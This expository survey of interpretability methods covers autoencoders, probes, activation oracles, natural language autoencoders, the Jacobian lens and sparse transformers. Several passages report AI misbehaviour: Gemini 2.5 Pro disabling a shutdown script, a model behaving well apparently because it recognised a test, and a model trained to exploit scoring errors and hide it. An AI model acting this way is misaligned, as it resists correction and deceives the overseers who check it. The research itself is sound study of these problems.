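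Engels and colleagues found that about half of the autoencoders' reconstruction error was predictable. The other half seemed to contain fewer features that a larger autoencoder could pick up, and new autoencoders trained on it did worse than those trained on the predictable half. It still caused a proportionate share of the damage when the reconstruction replaced the model's real activations. Large autoencoders also mostly struggled with the same passages as small ones. A larger autoencoder will therefore probably fill part of the gap, but it may not help much if someone's question involves one of the difficult passages.

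In 2024, Wes Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 Small with their autoencoder reconstructions and found that this disturbed the model's predictions roughly 2 to 4.5 times as much as moving each activation the same distance in a random direction. This suggested that autoencoders systematically miss things the model relies on. Later that year, Daniel Lee and Stefan Heimersheim pointed out that most random directions have little effect on a model's predictions, which makes the reconstruction errors look worse by comparison. Compared with random changes that resembled real activations more closely, the errors no longer stood out. The reconstructions still leave out part of each activation, but there is less reason to think that this part contains an unusual share of what matters.

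### Hilton's 0.01%

Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, which works on the theory of AI alignment, gives a far lower estimate than any of these measurements. According to *Media Monitor*, he wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, and that Cammarata's essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. *Media Monitor* does not say what the figure is a percentage of.

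If he was counting neurons with a usable label, his figure would contradict Cammarata's 90%. He may reject the labels, or he may be counting something else, such as interactions between neurons. For example, a network of 1,000 units has 499,500 pairs of units. A researcher who had labelled every unit correctly and worked out how 50 of the pairs interact could accurately report understanding 100% of the units or 0.01% of the pairs.

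An estimate based on how much of a model's behaviour people can predict from its mechanisms would give yet another number. Because Hilton's figure has no stated unit, it is best read as a strong way of saying how little he thinks anyone knows. We can't use it to estimate how likely an explanation of one answer is to be wrong, since the understood fraction might include what mattered for that answer, and a much larger fraction might not.

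### When other components make up for a missing one

Ablation is supposed to catch an analyst who has given credit to the wrong unit. It works less well when the rest of the model reacts to the removal. Suppose component A adds 1.0 to a logit difference. Component B adds a little in the same direction, and C holds the leading answer back:

| Component | Before removal | After removing A |
|---|---|---|
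| A | +1.0 | 0 |
| B | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Total | +0.7 | +0.4 |

The total falls by only 0.3 because B does more and C does less. An analyst who looked only at the total would underestimate A's contribution by 70%. If B and C had reacted slightly more strongly, A might have seemed to play no part.

Kevin Wang and colleagues found an example of this in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), their analysis of how GPT-2 Small supplies the final word of a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to "Mary". They identified three attention heads that copy the name "Mary" to the end of the sentence. When they removed all three, the logit difference between the two names dropped by only about 5%, because other heads that had contributed little until then took over the copying.

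Thomas McGrath and colleagues showed in *The Hydra Effect* (2023) that this also happens with whole layers of a larger model. Using a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family and prompts that required a factual answer, they calculated each layer's direct contribution to the right answer's logit. They also replaced each layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured the change in the final logit. The two measurements would have agreed if the later layers' outputs had stayed the same.

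For many attention layers, the second number was much smaller than the first. Typically a few later layers had changed their behavior and the rest had hardly responded. Some of the compensation came from late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the leading token and lowered it less after the removal, as C does in the table. McGrath and colleagues were surprised to find this in a model trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and would have been an obvious explanation for the backups.

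In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda removed single attention heads from several families of models running on ordinary text. The rest of the model partly compensated for the loss, by an amount that varied a great deal between prompts. Sometimes it overcompensated, so that removing a head that had supported an answer made the answer more likely. An analyst who saw only that result would conclude that the head had opposed the answer.

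They traced part of the effect to the model's final rescaling. Removing a head can make the residual stream smaller, so the rescaling divides it by a smaller number and everything that remains counts for more. If the divisor falls by 10%, for example, every other contribution rises by about 11%. The measured effect of the removal is then too small, even though no component has replaced the head's contribution.

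Defenders of tracing have a fairly good reply. An analyst can measure the direct contribution and the effect of removal separately, as McGrath and colleagues did, and report both. In the example, A's direct contribution to the answer was 1.0, and the effect of removing it was 0.3. The larger number is relevant to how the model computed its output, and the smaller one to whether the output would have been different without A. The attribution-graph experiments that hold later outputs fixed prevent some of the compensation during measurement.

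But only units that write straight to the output make direct contributions. An early "Texas" unit acts almost entirely through later layers, so an analyst who removes it sees those layers' ordinary response mixed with their compensation. The analyst can try removing the suspected backups at the same time, which works if the backups are known. Shilov and colleagues could do this with the six neurons behind "an" because they knew the whole group. On a partial map, the backups may be among the unidentified units.

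### Labels that hold on one dataset and fail on another

A neuron's label depends on the texts that someone used to write it. Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues tested how much this matters in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), using BERT, an early language model from Google. They collected the sentences in each of several datasets that most strongly activated a neuron, and people looked for a common theme. A neuron could have an obvious theme in one dataset and a different, equally obvious theme in another.

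The explanation is partly geometrical. A neuron measures how far a sentence lies in some direction, and each dataset covers only a small region of all possible sentences. The encyclopedia sentences that lie furthest in that direction may well resemble one another, and so may the furthest web forum questions, even if the two groups have nothing in common. Bolukbasi and colleagues found the same illusion for directions that combine several neurons, so replacing neurons with learned features doesn't automatically avoid it.

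A dictionary feature for "God" has since become a popular example. Researchers found it in a very small model in 2023, as Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts. Such features later turned out to be vaguer than they had seemed. A "God" feature might be active on anything religious or awe-inspiring, or on text with no visible connection to God.

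In 2023, Jing Huang, Christopher Potts and colleagues applied stricter tests in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They took labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL and checked whether each neuron was active on all the texts its label described and on no others. The label "years" would fail if its neuron was inactive on 1990 or active on prices. They then intervened on the neurons to see whether this changed how the model handled the concept. Even GPT-4's highest-confidence labels made many errors, and the neurons had little or no causal effect on the concepts named in their labels. Potts remains unpersuaded by the newer work. According to *Media Monitor*, he thinks Cammarata's essay is little more than a hunch and makes the underlying problems no easier.

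Some apparent failures are really failures of the labelling tool. Cammarata describes a "Titanic" neuron that seemed to respond to several unrelated things. On many of the puzzling passages it was detecting that the next word would be "boat", which the tool missed because it used only the preceding words. Better tools can fix such mistakes. A more direct remedy for a particular answer is to check the label again on texts similar to the prompt. If someone wants to know why a model misread a rental contract, the label needs to hold for contracts, and it matters little whether it also holds for poetry. This check takes extra work for each answer, and a library of ready-made labels doesn't include it.

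### What a partial map can still support

A map that leaves things out can still be useful if its users know how much is missing. Interpretability has an advantage here over most sciences, as Hyperdimensional also points out. Researchers can record everything that happens inside a network, which nobody can do with a living organism. So they can calculate how much the unnamed part contributed even when they can't say what it means. An analyst who reports that the named features account for +0.5 of a difference of +2.0 tells readers something true and also warns them not to rely on it too much.

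Measuring the remainder for each answer would let an analyst choose which answers to explain. If named features supply +1.8 of a +2.0 margin, most of the margin is labelled, so the explanation probably deserves some confidence. If they supply −0.4 when the margin is +0.5, the analyst should decline to explain the answer. Engels and colleagues found that the size of an autoencoder's error is largely predictable from the activation, which could help identify the bad cases early. An average score for a whole method is a poor substitute, because it can be high even when the remainder determines the close calls that people ask about.

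Cammarata is more hopeful. In the passages that thezvi quotes, he compares the work to a jigsaw or a crossword, where each part solved narrows down the rest. He thinks the whole network may even be easier to understand than only the parts people care about most. If so, it is hard to predict from today's gaps how quickly they will close.

The idea that each discovery makes the next one easier seems more plausible for neurons than for dictionaries. Every neuron is known even if it has no label yet, and the contribution of each unlabelled neuron can be measured separately. An autoencoder's error is a single vector per token, with no separate parts to label. The idea also fits badly with the finding that large dictionaries have trouble with the same passages as small ones.

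Even for neurons, the last few percent could matter. Cammarata doesn't yet understand 2–4% of neuron poles. If the same share of the 12,800 active neurons that Tigges and colleagues kept per token were poorly understood, 256 to 512 neurons would lack an explanation at every token. This estimate is rough, since it combines figures from two models and assumes that poorly understood neurons are active as often as others. But the circuit for verb agreement had only about 200 neurons, so a few hundred unexplained ones could easily determine an answer.

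An incomplete map can therefore support some claims much better than others. It can be well established that a unit mattered. If changing a "California" feature changes the answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento", later discoveries about other units won't undo that result, although they may change how people interpret the feature. The claim that a unit added 0.7 directly to the score is also safe, because it follows from the unit's activation and its writing vector. The claim that the named units account for a quarter of the margin is safe as long as somebody has measured the rest.

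The claim that a unit did not matter is much weaker than the claim that it did, because a backup may have hidden its role. A partial map also cannot show that nothing else mattered. Keeping a small circuit and ablating the rest, as Arora and colleagues did, can show only that the circuit is sufficient. The removed units may still have contributed in the original run, and they might change the answer on another prompt.

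Auditors and people affected by decisions often want to rule out a particular influence on an answer. An applicant who has been refused a loan, for example, may ask whether her ethnicity played any part. An analyst with a partial map could show that it did by finding a unit that represents ethnicity and demonstrating its effect on the answer. If the analyst finds no such unit, the applicant has learned very little, because the influence could lie in the unmapped part of the model, or in a combination of units labelled "postcode", "first name" and "school".

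## The view that targeted readings serve better than a whole map

An applicant who asks whether her ethnicity affected a loan decision wants to know about one property. Researchers could try to answer her by training a small detector for that property, running it on the model's activations, and testing whether the property influenced the decision. They would not need to label the rest of the model. Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind argues for this kind of work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains why the team stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks.

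### DeepMind's change of approach

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends that researchers start with a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, such as catching a model that hides its intentions. They would then choose a proxy task, which is a measurable task on today's models where success would be evidence of progress on the larger problem. The paper recommends trying prompting, steering, probes and reading the chain of thought before anything more complex.

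The team followed this advice when it investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted being shut down. The model was solving maths problems in a computer terminal and had been told that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its chain of thought and suspected that it was confused, because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they added an instruction that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied.

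This is probably a better answer to "why?" than a list of features would be, because anyone can check it by changing the prompt. However, it explains a tendency rather than a particular run, and it doesn't hold for every model. The research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction.

The DeepMind team's main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had stopped misbehaving in these tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. When Anthropic researchers computed a direction for this recognition and subtracted it from the activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than this simple direction. The DeepMind team notes that the direction might also contain something related to misalignment, so that subtracting it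 caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it, but they doubt that this happened.

They also think complete reverse-engineering is still far out of reach. They suspect that networks have some understandable structure behind their main behaviours, plus a long tail of messy rules of thumb that researchers have made little progress on. They are willing to leave those rules unstudied. That makes sense if the goal is to reduce the risk from a model's major tendencies, but the answer to an unusual question may well have depended on the tail.

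*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that pursuing scores on tasks will displace efforts to understand models. Studying a model's internals takes more resources than prompting, so if both are judged by the same scores, only projects that raise the scores will survive, whether or not they explain anything. The DeepMind team concedes that undirected research may produce the largest discoveries. Its members disagree about how much of it there should be, but they think the field currently has too much.

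Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple and boring but effective. He also said he wanted a portfolio of methods. In October 2026 he commented that Cammarata's findings did not change the big picture, which suggests that he hasn't returned to the older goal.

### How a linear probe works

A linear probe is a very small classifier that takes an activation vector as its input. For the residual stream x at some layer and token, it computes

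p = σ(w · x + b)

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The result p is the estimated probability that the property is present. If w · x + b is 2, p is about 0.88, and if it is −2, p is about 0.12.

To train a probe for harmful intent, researchers collect harmful and harmless requests, run the model on them and record x. Training then adjusts w and b, but not the model, to make p high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones. It minimises the average loss, which is −log p for a harmful request and −log(1 − p) for a harmless one. A simpler method sets w to the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. Running the probe takes one dot product per token.

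A probe's formula closely resembles the one for a neuron or an autoencoder feature, but the researcher chooses the probe's meaning in advance, so nobody has to guess a label afterwards. However, the chosen property may coincide with something else in the training texts. If all the harmful requests are short, for example, the probe may have learned to detect length instead of harm. Researchers therefore also test probes on kinds of text not used in training.

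### Probes against sparse autoencoders

DeepMind's team, which spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, had predicted that a classifier built from a few readable features would handle unfamiliar texts better than a probe on raw activations, presumably because the features would ignore accidental details. Lewis Smith, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (March 2025) that the probe did better.

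The task was to detect harmful intent in users' requests. The harder test used unfamiliar requests, including jailbreaks, which are worded to get around a model's safeguards. A linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar requests. A single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training examples, but a classifier using about twenty features could. That classifier did well on requests similar to the training examples and clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training autoencoders on chat data closed about half the gap.

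Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues ran a broader comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), using 113 classification datasets. They included conditions in which readable features should help, such as very few training examples, wrong labels, or test texts that differed from the training texts. Classifiers using these features did better than ordinary methods on some datasets. But researchers need to know beforehand when to use them, so the team used a separate set of examples to choose the best method for each dataset. Adding autoencoder classifiers to the ordinary methods they could choose from brought no consistent gain.

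Kenny Peng, Rajiv Movva and colleagues replied to results like these in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025). They think the negative results concern concepts that researchers could already name, and that autoencoders are valuable for finding unknown ones. DeepMind's team largely agrees. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* credits dictionary methods with discovering that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing, and with extracting a hidden goal. It also cites a counterexample by Nguyen and colleagues, who found that autoencoder features made better detectors of personal information, though not when the text was only in English.

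This defence is stronger for explaining answers than for monitoring. Someone who asks why a model recommended surgery often doesn't know which property mattered, and so can't train a probe for it. The experiments also measured detection, and a feature that detects poorly over thousands of texts may still have caused one particular answer. But the experiments do count against explanations based on a few features, because the linear probe found information about harmful intent that twenty features did not carry as reliably. Such an explanation may omit something the model represents clearly.

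### From "present" to "used"

Like a correctly labelled unit, an accurate probe shows only that the activations contain the information. To find out whether a loan model used what it represented about an applicant's ethnicity, researchers can remove the probe's direction from the activation. If w has length 1, the new activation is

x′ = x − (w · x) w

They then run the remaining layers and measure the change in the logit difference between "approve" and "refuse". If the difference goes from −1.0 to +0.4, the refusal depended on something along that direction. A better test is to patch in the value of w · x from an application that differs only in the applicant's name. Changing the activations by the same amount along a random direction shows how much of the effect any disturbance of that size would have caused.

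A positive result shows that this direction affected the decision, rather than only that ethnicity was represented. It doesn't show how it did so, and the direction might also carry information correlated with ethnicity, such as the neighbourhood. A null result proves little, because the model may hold the same information at other tokens or in a form that a linear probe can't read.

An investigator following DeepMind's own advice would start outside the model, by changing the name on the application and comparing the answers. The internal test becomes more useful when the clues to ethnicity are scattered through the application and are hard to change without altering the case itself.

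### Activation oracles

Researchers use a probe to answer one question about an activation. They can also train a language model, called an activation oracle, to answer many questions about another model's activations in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) developed the idea in *Activation Oracles* from an earlier method called LatentQA. The researcher records activations from the model under study and feeds them into the oracle with a written question such as "What is this model trying to do?"

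According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), the standard training has three parts. One uses conversations with questions whose answers the researchers know, for instance because an instruction told the model how to behave. Another uses yes-or-no classification tasks. In the third, the oracle uses activations recorded on web text to predict the words that came before or after. Karvonen and colleagues found that a wider mix of training data consistently improved the answers, including on tasks unlike those in training.

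To measure accuracy, researchers usually plant something in a model and check whether the oracle finds it. In one example, a model had learned to play Taboo, where it must help the user guess a secret word without saying it. The oracle identified both the game and the word, "tree", from the model's activations.

Accuracy on such tests can mislead because an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and then work out the answer from that text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* calls this text inversion. Suppose someone records an activation from the Dallas prompt and asks the oracle which state the model is representing. The oracle could recover "Dallas" and use its own knowledge to answer "Texas", even if the model had gone straight from Dallas to Austin. The answer would then misdescribe the model's computation, although Dallas is in Texas.

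Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained their own oracles and found two further problems. Rewording a question changed scores by as much as 10% in either direction. When they asked why a model had responded as it did to a request about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle confidently described how users choose memorable brand names, which had nothing to do with the request. Their training recipe was minimal, which probably made both problems worse.

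### Natural language autoencoders

The main method in that study does without questions. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models that begin as copies of the one under study. The verbaliser receives an activation x in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor sees only the description and has to produce the original vector. Calling its attempt x̂, training minimises

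loss = average of |x − x̂|²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement, with descriptions that lead to a smaller error becoming more likely. The team measures success as the share of variance explained:

1 − (average of |x − x̂|²) / (average of |x − x̄|²)

where x̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. The finished autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6–0.8, so between a fifth and two fifths of the variance is missing from the reconstruction.

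A reading is a few short paragraphs. In one case, the team gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and took a reading at the line break. The reading described playful verse about an animal and repeatedly suggested "rabbit" as the ending. This matches what Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku using learned features.

A reading of this kind shows at most that the activation contains a plan, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the plan affected the answer. They edited the description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference Δ between the two vectors. Then they changed the activation at the line break to

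x + α |x| Δ / |Δ|

where α sets the strength. At sufficient strength, "rabbit" disappeared from the model's endings, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Simply replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on the rhyme in Opus 4.6, though it did in Haiku at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the plan. So the description captured something the model used, but perhaps only part of the plan or not at the most important layer.

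Another experiment is stronger evidence because the edit didn't include the new answer. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while a system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. The model usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the reading, and the resulting change to the activation produced more odd numbers than a random change did. However, the original behaviour was brittle, and they couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

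Readings also helped explain one wrong report. The model was asked to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool that researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. It reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The readings suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool and relied on that. An attribution graph supported this account. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model was still reading the problem, and the model attended more to its earlier result than to the tool's. The readings suggested what to look for, but most of the evidence that the earlier result influenced the answer came from the tracing.

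### Why a fluent reading may be invented

The loss rewards accurate reconstruction, whether or not the descriptions are true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions made false statements about the input text at a substantial rate, which further training didn't reduce. One description said a passage mentioned a particular book of Korean royal annals, when the passage was only about Korean historical records in general. Another quoted a nonexistent introduction to the rabbit poem.

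The verbalisers' initial training may also encourage invention. Untrained verbalisers write nonsense, so the researchers first trained them on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. They asked Opus to imagine what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of a text. Opus saw only the text, not the activations, so the verbalisers may have learned to write plausible guesses about a model's thoughts. Reinforcement then corrects those guesses only where they affect reconstruction.

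The team has some ways to tell which claims in a description are more likely to be true. General themes are more reliable than names or quotations, and so are claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens. Deleting true claims also harms the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, though this test is too noisy to settle a single case. Paraphrasing a description or translating it into French hardly affected the reconstruction, so the researchers saw little sign that the two models were communicating in a hidden code.

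These checks cover statements about the input, which anyone can compare with the text. The statements that would explain an answer are about the model's intentions or beliefs, and they can't be checked this way. The team showed that the readings as a whole become more informative with training, using facts it knew the activations should contain, such as a user's occupation. But the team also says that a language model with access to the full input would probably do well on all these tests.

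*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* goes further, arguing that such methods fail for both understanding and monitoring models because nobody can tell which part of the activation led to the description. That seems too harsh, given how the methods performed in an auditing exercise. Researchers had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. AI agents using a natural language autoencoder could discover the cause of the model's behavior without seeing the training data, whereas sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. But the choice of layer mattered, since readings taken two thirds of the way through the model didn't reveal the cause.

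An omission from a reading is even weaker evidence than a claim it contains. In one test, Opus 4.6 wrote that it suspected it was being evaluated, but this suspicion did not appear in the readings at neighbouring tokens.

### The words a model is disposed to say

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) start from a narrower question: which words does an activation make the model more likely to say, now or later? They calculate the answer from the model itself, without training a second network.

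Take the residual stream x at one layer and token. A tiny change in x will alter the final vector h at that token and at later ones. A matrix of derivatives describes how. On a single prompt, this matrix would mix the model's general tendency to mention a concept with whatever it happens to be doing with the concept there. The researchers therefore average over many positions t, later positions t′ and a thousand prompts:

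J = average of ∂h(t′) / ∂x(t)

The score for a word y, apart from the usual rescaling, is

score(y) = u(y) · J x

where u(y) is the vector the model stores for producing that word. Combining u(y) with J gives a single vector v(y) for each word, so the score is just v(y) · x. It works like a linear probe, except that nobody has to collect labelled examples. The method is called the Jacobian lens, and its output is a ranked list of words.

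Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Typically about 25 of these word vectors are active at once, and together they account for less than 10% of the variance in the activations. Readable content appears about a third of the way through the model and is replaced by the next word shortly before the end.

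To test whether "spider" matters, the researchers measure how much of v(spider) and v(ant) the activation contains and exchange the two amounts. If the vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, and the amounts are 5 and 1, the new activation is

x′ = x − 4 v(spider) + 4 v(ant)

and everything else stays the same. After this swap the model's answer changes from 8 to 6. In a set of 50 such two-step questions, swapping the unspoken step produced the matching new answer in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on Haiku 4.5.

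Because the lens selects directions that affect output, v(ant) might simply contain some "6". Gurnee and colleagues found that swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer, which is good evidence that the model used the animal to reach the number. They also replaced France with China in prompts about a country's capital, language and continent, and the same swap changed all three answers to fit China. Over a wider range of subjects, only 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, or 101 at double strength, and swaps of number words did especially badly.

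### What can and cannot be put into words

The clearest demonstration that information can be present without being used comes from passages in a language the text never names. Gurnee and colleagues swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the activations and gave the model different tasks:

| Task | Original answer | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
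| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language partway | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the name of the language appeared in the lens about equally often for every kind of task. Someone who read only the activations could not have told that the name mattered when the model identified an author but not when it continued the text. The model must have used other information about the language to keep writing in Spanish.

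The study also tested ordinary probes on 90 two-step questions. The researchers built a probe for the unspoken step from average activations, then split it into a part made of word vectors and a remainder. The word part made up about 10–15% of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers kept the relevant word vectors at their original values. Most of what makes a probe accurate may therefore have little to do with how the model reached its answer.

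Gurnee and colleagues call the set of word-like activations a workspace, after a theory of human consciousness in which a few pieces of information become available to many mental processes. They take no position on whether the model has experiences. Their evidence suggests that the model relies on the workspace when it has to report something or combine facts flexibly, and much less for routine processing. When they removed the strongest word vectors, accuracy on two-step questions fell to near zero, while scores on multiple-choice knowledge tests barely changed. Performance on maths problems fell less if the model wrote out its steps, perhaps because the written steps served some of the same function as the workspace.

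Others have begun to check the results on models they can inspect. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example, and *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nanda replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, note that many of the 25 active words are redundant and that later analyses found about six coherent ideas in total.

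Most people would accept the word "spider", together with a successful swap, as a short answer to a question like "Why eight?", but that answer is incomplete. The lens lists words without showing how they relate, does poorly on concepts that need several tokens, and produces some lists that no one can interpret. It also gives little information about where the model's choice of wording or grammar came from.

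Nobody can yet predict which computations will pass through the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful behaviour might bypass it if training had reinforced the behaviour until it became automatic. A prejudice in a loan model could do the same, so a missing word or a failed swap would not rule it out.

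## The view that models should be built to be explainable

Researchers apply feature maps, neuron labels and probes to a model that has already been trained to predict text. Nothing in that training rewarded the model for computing in a way people can follow. Some researchers conclude that explanations added afterwards will always be hard to trust.

Cynthia Rudin made the best-known version of this argument in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argues that an explanation that matched a model completely would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong about the model somewhere, and its readers can't tell where. Madsen and colleagues apply similar reasoning to language models. They accept that a probe or a sparse autoencoder can in principle give a correct explanation, but they say ordinary training does nothing to guarantee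 it. They want developers to make the explanation part of how the model computes its output.

Researchers have tried to build explainable models in two ways. A team at OpenAI simplified the whole network, which took an enormous amount of computation. Guide Labs, the company behind the work of Madsen and colleagues, left most of the network opaque but made its last step readable.

### Training with most weights at zero

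A model's weights are the numbers that connect its parts. In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, nearly all of them are nonzero, so every neuron reads from and writes to the whole residual stream. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers with far fewer nonzero weights, only about one in a thousand in the sparsest. A neuron with so few connections can't easily spread a concept over many entries of the stream, which encourages training to keep concepts separate.

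After every training step, the researchers kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with a dense model and gradually reduced the number of nonzero weights, usually over the first half of training. The models learned to continue Python code.

The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks that require a model to choose between two continuations. For each task, a pruning algorithm searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it with every other unit fixed at its average activation. The units were very small, such as one neuron or one entry of the residual stream that a layer reads. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than equally accurate circuits in a dense model. The two models predicted code equally well overall, so the difference wasn't simply due to the sparse model being weaker. Removing only the circuit severely harmed performance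 on the task, so the model needed those units.

### A circuit for closing a string

In Python, a piece of text must end with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that it began with. Gao and colleagues describe the complete circuit that one sparse model uses to match the marks. The circuit has 12 units and 9 connections.

The first MLP layer computes two numbers at the opening quotation mark. One is positive for both single and double marks, so it indicates that a string has opened. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Several layers later, an attention head uses the first number to find the opening mark and copies the second to the position where the string has to close. The sign of the copied number makes the model favour the matching closing mark.

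This explanation includes how the head found the right token, a step that attribution graphs with frozen attention leave out. But it describes only what these parts do on this task. The circuit uses 9 of their 41 connections to the rest of the network, and some of the units also respond to other things in ordinary code.

Another circuit, which determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, allowed a harder test. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and a later head takes a high average to mean the list is nested. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Two opening brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, and the model correctly closes both. Two among forty tokens give an average of 0.05, so the model should mistakenly close only one.

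The researchers found this error in the full, unpruned model when they used long lists. They could also cause the opposite error by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a simple list. Dense models of similar ability had the same weakness with long lists. Predicting unfamiliar mistakes is better evidence for an explanation than passing an ablation test, because ablation tests a circuit on the same behaviour that researchers used to find it.

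The team worked out only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. A later study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examines single weights instead of circuits. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

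### The price, and a bridge to dense models

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. AI chips are fast because they multiply large blocks of numbers at once, and they waste most of that speed when a few nonzero weights are scattered among zeros. Gao and colleagues found that wider models with the same number of nonzero weights were more capable and easier to interpret, but they had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They conclude that building a frontier model this way is not feasible.

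They therefore tried to link a sparse model to an existing dense one. Before every attention and MLP layer, they added a bridge, a pair of small translators that convert the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back. They trained the sparse model and the bridges together so that a computation could start in one model, switch to the other, and still produce nearly the same output as the dense model.

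In one test, both models read a string that opened with a double quotation mark. The researchers changed the sparse model's "quote type" value to what it would have been for a single quotation mark, then used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A similar edit, meant to make it end a line of code with a colon, had a weaker effect.

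These preliminary results suggest that the dense model holds the same information in a form the bridge can translate, but they don't show that it follows the same steps. Gao and colleagues also note that each bridge amounts to a sparse autoencoder, so the approach brings back the separately trained component that the project was meant to avoid.

### Two conditions for a faithful explanation

Madsen and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it meets two conditions. The first is agreement, which means that the explanation predicts what happens when someone intervenes on the model:

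|observed change − predicted change| ≤ ξ

Here ξ is a tolerance. If an explanation attributes 0.7 of the logit for "Austin" to the concept "Texas", removing that concept should lower the logit by about 0.7.

The second condition is validity, which means that training prepared the model for the intervention. Otherwise the result may show only how the model reacts to an unfamiliar situation. For example, Templeton and colleagues set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its highest recorded value, which was well outside anything in Claude 3 Sonnet's training.

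Agreement alone is a fairly weak requirement, because even in an ordinary model, a last-layer neuron's direct contribution to a logit predicts the effect of removing that contribution, apart from the final rescaling. Madsen and colleagues therefore set further conditions for calling a model inherently interpretable. The units in the explanation must be part of the computation, their labels must be accurate, and the units together must account for a stated share of the output.

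### Steerling-8B

Guide Labs built Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, to meet these requirements. It is a diffusion language model, which starts with a block of 64 blank tokens and fills them in any order. During training, the team replaced random tokens with blanks and had the model restore them. Because the model learned to treat a blank as missing information, researchers can blank out a word in the prompt to test whether it affected the answer without creating an unfamiliar input.

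Just before the output, a concept layer splits the final vector h into three parts:

h = K + U + R

K is a weighted sum of vectors for 33,732 concepts that the team labelled before training. U is the same kind of sum for about three times as many concepts that the model learned without labels, and R is whatever remains. The logit splits in the same way:

ℓ(y) = K · u(y) + U · u(y) + R · u(y)

Anyone can read off exactly how much each concept added to a token's score. In the finished model, at most 32 labelled and 128 unlabelled concepts contribute at each token.

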